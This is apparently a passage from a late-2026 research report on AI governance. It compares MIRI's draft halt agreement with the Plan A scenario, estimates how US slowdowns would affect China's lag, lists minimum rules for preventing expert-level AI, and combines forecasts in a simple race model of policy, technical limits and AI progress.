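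One of the draft's assumptions has become weaker since publication. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models couldn't speed up AI research much, so controlling training was enough. METR's study suggests that AI now speeds up research at Anthropic considerably. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such models exist, governments also have to control how people use them, which requires more intrusive checks. It is much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing forbidden research than whether a data centre is training a new model.

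### Plan A

The AI Futures Project also wants a deal between the US and China, but one that would let AI development continue. In its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Under Plan A, companies in several countries would keep building stronger models, but slowly and under mutual verification. To let outsiders check their work, they would publish "everything but the model weights", as the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal, because each country could take time over safety without fearing that the others would race ahead.

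| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 |
| Frontier development | Stops | Continues slowly in several countries |
| Research on general-purpose AI | Banned or controlled | Continues in the open |
| Would it keep AI below expert level? | Yes, if it works | No |

The last row follows from the scenario's economics, in which only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. AI could hardly replace that many people without reaching expert level in most jobs. Plan A bans runaway self-improvement and gives society a decade to adapt to very capable AI, so it is a plan for getting through expert level safely. Someone who wants to keep AI below that level would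 need something closer to MIRI's draft.

Both plans rely on chips being scarce and large data centres being easy to see. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau describes Plan A as an international bargain around compute. But Plan A lets research continue, so better algorithms would steadily reduce the compute that a secret project needs. Openness may help by showing governments how fast this is happening, but it also gives a cheater the latest methods.

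### Objections to a halt

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so if only one were limited, AI could still improve through the other. They want the research ban to be narrow and point to precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

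The precedents show that governments can restrict research, but not that a ban on AI research would be legal or effective. US courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the main test case in 1979. Another of the precedents, the US controls on cryptography, is discouraging because the government relaxed them in 1996 and strong encryption is now in every phone. AI methods resemble cryptography more than nuclear weapons, because millions of people know the basics and using them requires no rare material.

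The agreement would concentrate power by letting governments monitor researchers and decide what every large group of chips may do. The authors accept that a government could abuse this power, but they think it would be worse if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in history. To reduce the risk of government abuse, the authors propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

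This reply is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far off or impossible would see the surveillance as a real drawback with little benefit. The draft also gives the US and China a veto over every major decision, so other countries would have to trust two rivals to govern AI.

A halt would delay medical and scientific advances that stronger models might bring, hurt AI companies and their investors, and cause the US to lose its lead. The proposal would reduce these losses by keeping today's models available and allowing specialised AI. Its proponents argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the remaining losses.

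The case for a ban lasting decades depends heavily on that 10% figure. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. A 1% risk would still be enormous, but it would make such a long ban harder to justify.

Supporters of faster development reject the premise. Semafor reports that they criticised even Plan A as the work of "doomers". Kokotajlo answered that his group isn't against growth, but that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they avoid its dangers.

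Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the full agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures. They also admit that small clusters would be hard to find and that verification technology is immature.

Their closest model, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. The authors say an AI agreement can't tolerate even one such failure, because a single superintelligence could endanger everyone. A single breach of a limit below expert level would matter less if the cheater kept its model secret, but other countries would then have little reason to keep holding back. The draft is more convincing about what a lasting halt would require than about whether governments would accept one.

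### Would limits in one country hold?

If the US limited AI on its own, Chinese companies could continue developing it. Amodei accepts that this limits any American slowdown, and says one longer than the US lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk argued that this lead is safer than it looks. Chinese models are about six to seven months behind, but the article estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American work. It adds the current lag of about seven months to the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation. Chinese developers also benefit from cheaper training data and from methods that others have already shown to work.

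ChinaTalk infers that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow and would slow down too. The table uses a simple calculation to test how much that would help, assuming Chinese developers' own work keeps advancing as fast as the American frontier does now. It shows how long they would take to catch up if following kept helping them as much as it does today (a gap of 7 months), and if they had only their own work (13.5 months).

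| US pace after a limit | Catch-up if following helps as much as now | Catch-up on their own work alone |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 months | 13.5 months |
| Half of today's pace | 14 months | 27 months |
| Three quarters of today's pace | 28 months | 54 months |

The answer is probably between the two columns, because Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models but would find less to copy as they got closer. The United States could therefore halve its pace for one to two years before losing its lead. That would be enough time for a sharp slowdown, but not enough to keep systems below expert level in the long term.

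A strict cap on research compute could use up the lead sooner. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would cut an American company's research compute by a factor of 4.4, and the Institute for Progress equates a 16-fold advantage in compute with a 13-month lead. If Chinese companies give research the same share of their compute as American ones do without the cap, the lead would eventually shrink by

13 × log(4.4)/log(16) = 7 months

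That would leave a six-month lead from compute, and distillation could erase much or all of it. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. That seems right for mild restrictions, but a cap this strict would leave little of the lead, if any.

Recent events support the claim that Chinese companies depend on American technology. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot, which trains its Kimi models on rented chips, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

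Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have made distillation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing distillation mainly affects smaller updates, while losing rented chips affects the large pretraining runs for flagship models.

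The evidence on the two companies comes mostly from anonymous sources. Moonshot denies that its latest model owes its gains to distillation. The delays also show what happens when the US cuts off access, which is different from a US slowdown. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers could still rent chips and learn from every model already released. They are also adapting to the limits, and Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size.

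It is harder to predict what Chinese companies would do after catching up. Some in China think that copying keeps them in second place. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that distillation could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If American progress stalled, other Chinese companies would have more reason to invest in original research. Barnett's results suggest they could do a lot of it with the chips they have.

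Qian doubts that China's other strengths would let it pull ahead during a slowdown. Its large electricity supply can't replace missing chips, and most leading researchers of Chinese origin who work in the US stay there. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. A shortage of chips would probably slow China's progress for some years but wouldn't stop it. An American limit would therefore slow China somewhat, mostly while Chinese companies were still behind.

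If American companies waited an extra six months to release new models, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy them, and the US lead might stay the same or grow. But release delays don't slow development itself, so they wouldn't keep AI below expert level.

Even a joint limit by the two countries would eventually fail unless other countries joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years.

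### The minimum set of rules

Lasting prevention needs at least five measures, because each one closes a route that the others leave open.

| Measure | Route it closes | Closest equivalent in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A falling ceiling on all training of a model | Larger training runs | EU and Californian compute thresholds, which only trigger safety duties |
| Limits on research into better training methods | More capability from the same compute | None in force; California's expert panel proposes a cap on recursive self-improvement |
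| Limits on using existing models for AI research | Gains at run time and from AI researchers | Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait |
| A register of large chip clusters, with checks on their use | Secret training | US licences for overseas computing used by Chinese companies |
| A US–China agreement that others join or have to respect | Development in other countries | A dialogue that can't bind either government |

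A government that wanted only a few years' delay could do less. For example, it could leave research alone and keep lowering the limit on the size of training runs until the permitted runs became too small to monitor. It could also act without China for a year or two.

The chip register is the most advanced of the five. VOA reports that, under the US rule on overseas computing, some data centre operators already serving Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case. This gives the government some practice in supervising large computing facilities. But the rule covers who uses the chips, and keeping systems below expert level would require checking what everyone does with them, including American companies.

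Scher and colleagues expect that secure monitoring devices built into chips will take two to five more years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be present in the data centres, and the draft agreement would require operators to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

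## How do forecasters weigh the two causes?

No forecasting platform or survey seems to have asked directly whether a law, a technical limit or expert-level AI will come first. Forecasters have estimated parts of the answer, such as when AI will match professionals and how likely governments are to restrict it. As of early December 2026, the largest gap is the chance of a technical stall, which has no good published estimate. Readers can still combine the existing estimates with guesses for the missing numbers, mainly to learn which assumptions matter most.

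### Forecasts of government action

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

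Forecasters who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to EU powers that were about to take effect. Others thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models. Even an order that did count would delay a release but not development.

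Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has asked about measures that are closer to a limit on development.

| Event | Date of forecast | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restricts compute capacity | June 2026 | Before 2050 | 40% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | June 2026 | Before 2029 | 9% |
| US and China join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | August 2025 | 2030 | 17% |
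| The same treaty | August 2025 | 2040 | 36% |
| US law, regulation or executive order requires safety checks on AI models | October 2025 | Before 20 January 2029 | 25% |
| US government has a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI | October 2025 | Before 2028 | 10% |

The treaty in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is more likely than the agreement, partly because it would only have to monitor AI development. Metaculus' two October 2025 questions concern testing and deployment, so both could resolve "yes" even if capability growth didn't slow. The 2025 forecasts were also made before the Hugging Face attack and the US midterm elections.

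Prediction markets have the same problem with wording. On 25 April 2026, Polymarket traders gave a federal AI safety bill a 27% chance of becoming law by the end of the year, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2026). A limit on training would count, but so would a ban on certain uses or a requirement for human oversight. The market had only about $12,500 in visible orders, so a few small trades could move the price, which had risen ten percentage points in a week.

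Forecasters have tended to underestimate executive action. In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) showed an 11% chance of new US export controls or restrictions explicitly targeting frontier model development by 31 July 2026. The order against Anthropic's models came in June, although it is debatable whether limiting access to finished models counts as targeting their development. Legislation has been slower, and none of the main federal AI bills had passed by early December.

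Some sceptics have become less sure that governments will leave AI alone. In July 2026, Faster, Please!'s *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* listed its author's reasons for doubting that a slowdown would happen, including political polarisation, competition with China and the slow pace of social media regulation. But he thought prediction markets might be pointing to one after all.

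### Forecasts of pauses and stalls

Expectations of a voluntary pause have changed much faster. In June 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of these companies would announce before 2026 a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size. By September 2026, OpenAI had twice stopped training its most capable models. On 10 October, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). That price doesn't indicate how long a pause would last.

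There is no comparable forecast of a technical stall. The closest is a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* about the factors that would enable or block AGI. The institute's surveys also describe a "slow progress" scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. A stall, a law or years of steady but modest gains could all lead to that scenario, so its probability can't be read as the probability of a stall.

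In August 2025, METR (2025) published forecasts of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, the opposite of a slowdown. Experts thought this more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. But someone who doubts an acceleration may expect the current pace to continue. Naam argues that AI's feedback on its own development is too weak to sustain itself, but doesn't put a probability on a stall either.

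A forecasting platform could fill the gap by asking, for example, whether the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by less than 7 points in any 12-month period ending before 2030. A panel would then have to judge what caused the slowdown, which is probably one reason nobody has asked such a question.

### What arrival dates assume

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The survey used the strict standard for AGI, under which a system must outperform nine in ten professionals.

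These dates allow for every kind of delay, including laws, chip shortages and wars, while the AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The two groups could therefore agree about the technology and still publish very different dates.

Suppose expert-level AI arrives at a yearly rate of 0.40 if nothing slows development. A rate is the chance per unit of time over a very short period, so the chance over a whole year is 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33%. Suppose also that laws and technical limits together cause a slowdown at a yearly rate of 0.20, and that after the slowdown expert-level AI arrives at a rate of only 0.05.

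| | Nothing slows development | Slowdowns possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of expert level within | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 90% chance of expert level within | 5.8 years | 26 years |

The possibility of a slowdown hardly changes the median date, but adds 20 years to the date by which expert-level AI is 90% likely. Forecasters with similar medians can therefore disagree greatly about policy. Readers also can't tell the cause of a long tail of late dates from the dates alone, since the forecaster may be thinking of a law, a shortage or a missing scientific idea.

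It would also be wrong to take a date like 2050 and then add a delay for regulation, since the forecast already includes one.

### How accurate forecasters have been

Most forecasters have underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. Most panelists expected AI to handle three-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's test by the end of 2026, and AI did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September.

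However, forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Their accuracy also depends on the measure used. Todd considers *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario published in 2025, one of the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Naam points out that in the scenario, AI could complete tasks of about 11 hours with 80% success by July 2026, while the figure for real research tasks inside OpenAI was about 15 minutes. He admits that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable, and that he too could be underestimating AI.

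Survey estimates of when AI will reach expert level should therefore be moved earlier, particularly for work that software can check. The correction should be smaller for an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, because AI has progressed much less on tests of real jobs.

### Conditional forecasts are not causal

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that using such forecasts to estimate a policy's effect has a known flaw, because two events can go together without one causing the other.

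For example, Metaculus asked when AI would be able to develop AI software if the US restricted compute before 2026, and if it didn't. The 12 forecasters gave July 2028 with a restriction and April 2027 without one, a difference of 15 months. That difference could reflect the effect of the restriction, but it would probably understate it, because a government that restricted compute so early would likely have been alarmed by rapid progress. Nobody can check the July 2028 date, because the US imposed no such restriction and Metaculus annulled that half of the question.

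In July 2025, another pair of forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of US compute restrictions before 2050 at 30% if machines matched human intelligence by 2040, and at 15% if they didn't. The 52 forecasters evidently thought that more capable AI makes regulation more likely. But the 30% includes restrictions that come after AI has matched people, so it isn't the chance that regulation comes first. A year later the overall forecast was 40%, higher than both figures, which suggests that forecasters now expect more regulation whatever AI can do.

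AI forecasters could soon make it easy to ask many more questions of this kind. Astral Codex Ten reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But in tests about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions.

### A simple way to combine the estimates

One can treat the question as a race between three events: a policy that slows AI sharply, a technical limit that does so, and expert-level AI. If they have constant yearly rates of a, b and e, and none affects the others, the chance that policy comes first is

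a / (a + b + e)

If the rates are 0.10 for policy, 0.10 for technical limits and 0.40 for expert level, policy has a 17% chance (0.10/0.60) of coming first. Technical limits have the same chance, and expert level has a 67% chance. These rates are illustrative, and the table shows the results for other rates.

| Rates (policy, technical, expert level) | Policy first | Technical limit first | Expert level first | Policy's share of slowdowns |
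|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.02 | 45% | 45% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.40 | 29% | 14% | 57% | 67% |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 33% |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 | 8% | 31% | 62% | 20% |

The first three rows differ only in how soon AI reaches expert level. The chance of any slowdown ranges from 33% to 91% across them, but policy's share of the slowdowns stays at 50% because that share, a/(a + b), doesn't depend on the arrival date. Two people can therefore disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive and still agree on which cause is more likely to slow AI first.

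Someone who is unsure of a rate should calculate the probability for each possible rate and then average those probabilities, rather than averaging the rates first. If the expert-level rate is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.05, the chance that policy comes first is 17% at the higher rate and 40% at the lower one, which averages to 28%. Putting the average rate of 0.225 into the formula would give 24%.

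A published probability p over T years converts to a constant annual rate of −ln(1 − p)/T. The experts' 50% chance of a restricted release by the end of 2030 gives a rate of 0.15, and the 9% chance of a US–China agreement before 2029 gives about 0.04. The estimate above of a 15% chance by March 2028 gives about 0.12. It is closer than either to the event that matters here, a sharp slowdown caused by policy, because it concerns a rule that slows capability growth at most leading developers. But such a rule might slow growth by much less than half, so 0.10 is probably a little high for a sharp slowdown.

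The technical rate is harder to set, and it will probably rise towards the end of the decade, when money and chips are most likely to run short. If the technical rate is 0.02 for the first two years and 0.10 after that, the chance that a technical limit comes first falls from 17% to 8%. The chance that policy comes first rises by only one percentage point, and most of the difference is a higher chance that AI reaches expert level first.

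### When the causes affect each other

The formula also assumes that the three events are independent, which they aren't. The table starts from the same rates of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 and adds one connection at a time. All the numbers are again illustrative.

| Assumption | Policy first | Technical limit first | Expert level first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Policy and expert-level rates both double after a year | 17% | 13% | 70% |
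| An incident raises the policy rate to 0.50 | 26% | 15% | 59% |
| A mild shortage, with no effect on policy | 17% | 23% | 60% |
| A mild shortage that halves the policy rate | 14% | 24% | 61% |
| A mild shortage that doubles the policy rate | 21% | 21% | 57% |

More capable systems make regulation more urgent, but they also bring expert level closer. If the rate at which regulation arrives and the rate at which AI approaches expert level both double, the two effects nearly cancel. Rising capability makes regulation more likely to slow AI before it reaches expert level only if politicians react faster than the remaining gap closes.

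**Incidents** help policy more, because they can change politicians' minds without making AI more capable. In the example, a serious incident happens at a rate of 0.25 and raises the policy rate from 0.10 to 0.50. After it, policy has a 0.50/1.00 = 50% chance of coming first. Before it, the chance is

(0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50) / (0.60 + 0.25) = 26%

The result depends on how bad an incident has to be to move politicians. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. That is about a 16% chance by 2031, or a yearly rate of 0.03. If politicians would act only after a disaster of that size, policy's chance rises by only one point, to 18%. But smaller incidents may be enough, since the Hugging Face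 attack killed nobody and still built support for a law in Congress.

A technical slowdown can lower demand for regulation. The last three rows of the table assume a mild shortage starts at a rate of 0.30, doubles the technical rate to 0.20 and cuts the expert-level rate to 0.25. If politicians then lose interest in AI, or don't want to hurt a struggling industry, policy's chance of coming first falls from 17% to 14%.

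A loss of interest in regulation would also matter after a sharp technical slowdown. Suppose a stall halves the expert-level rate to 0.20. If the policy rate stays at 0.10, a law has a 33% chance of arriving before expert-level AI. If the policy rate drops to 0.03, the chance is 13%. A stall would give legislators more time, but the loss of interest could cancel that benefit.

Scarce chips, by contrast, make a limit easier to enforce. Governments would have to block about 63% of new capacity to halve the current growth of AI compute. If a shortage had already cut growth from threefold to twofold a year, they could reach the same pace by blocking only about 27% of the smaller additions.

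In that case, naming a single cause would be misleading. The shortage alone would slow compute growth by 37%, and blocking 27% of additions would slow it by 18% if there were no shortage. If AI progress slowed in proportion, neither would cause a sharp slowdown alone, but together they would. A forecasting question that offered only policy or technology as answers would then have no correct answer.
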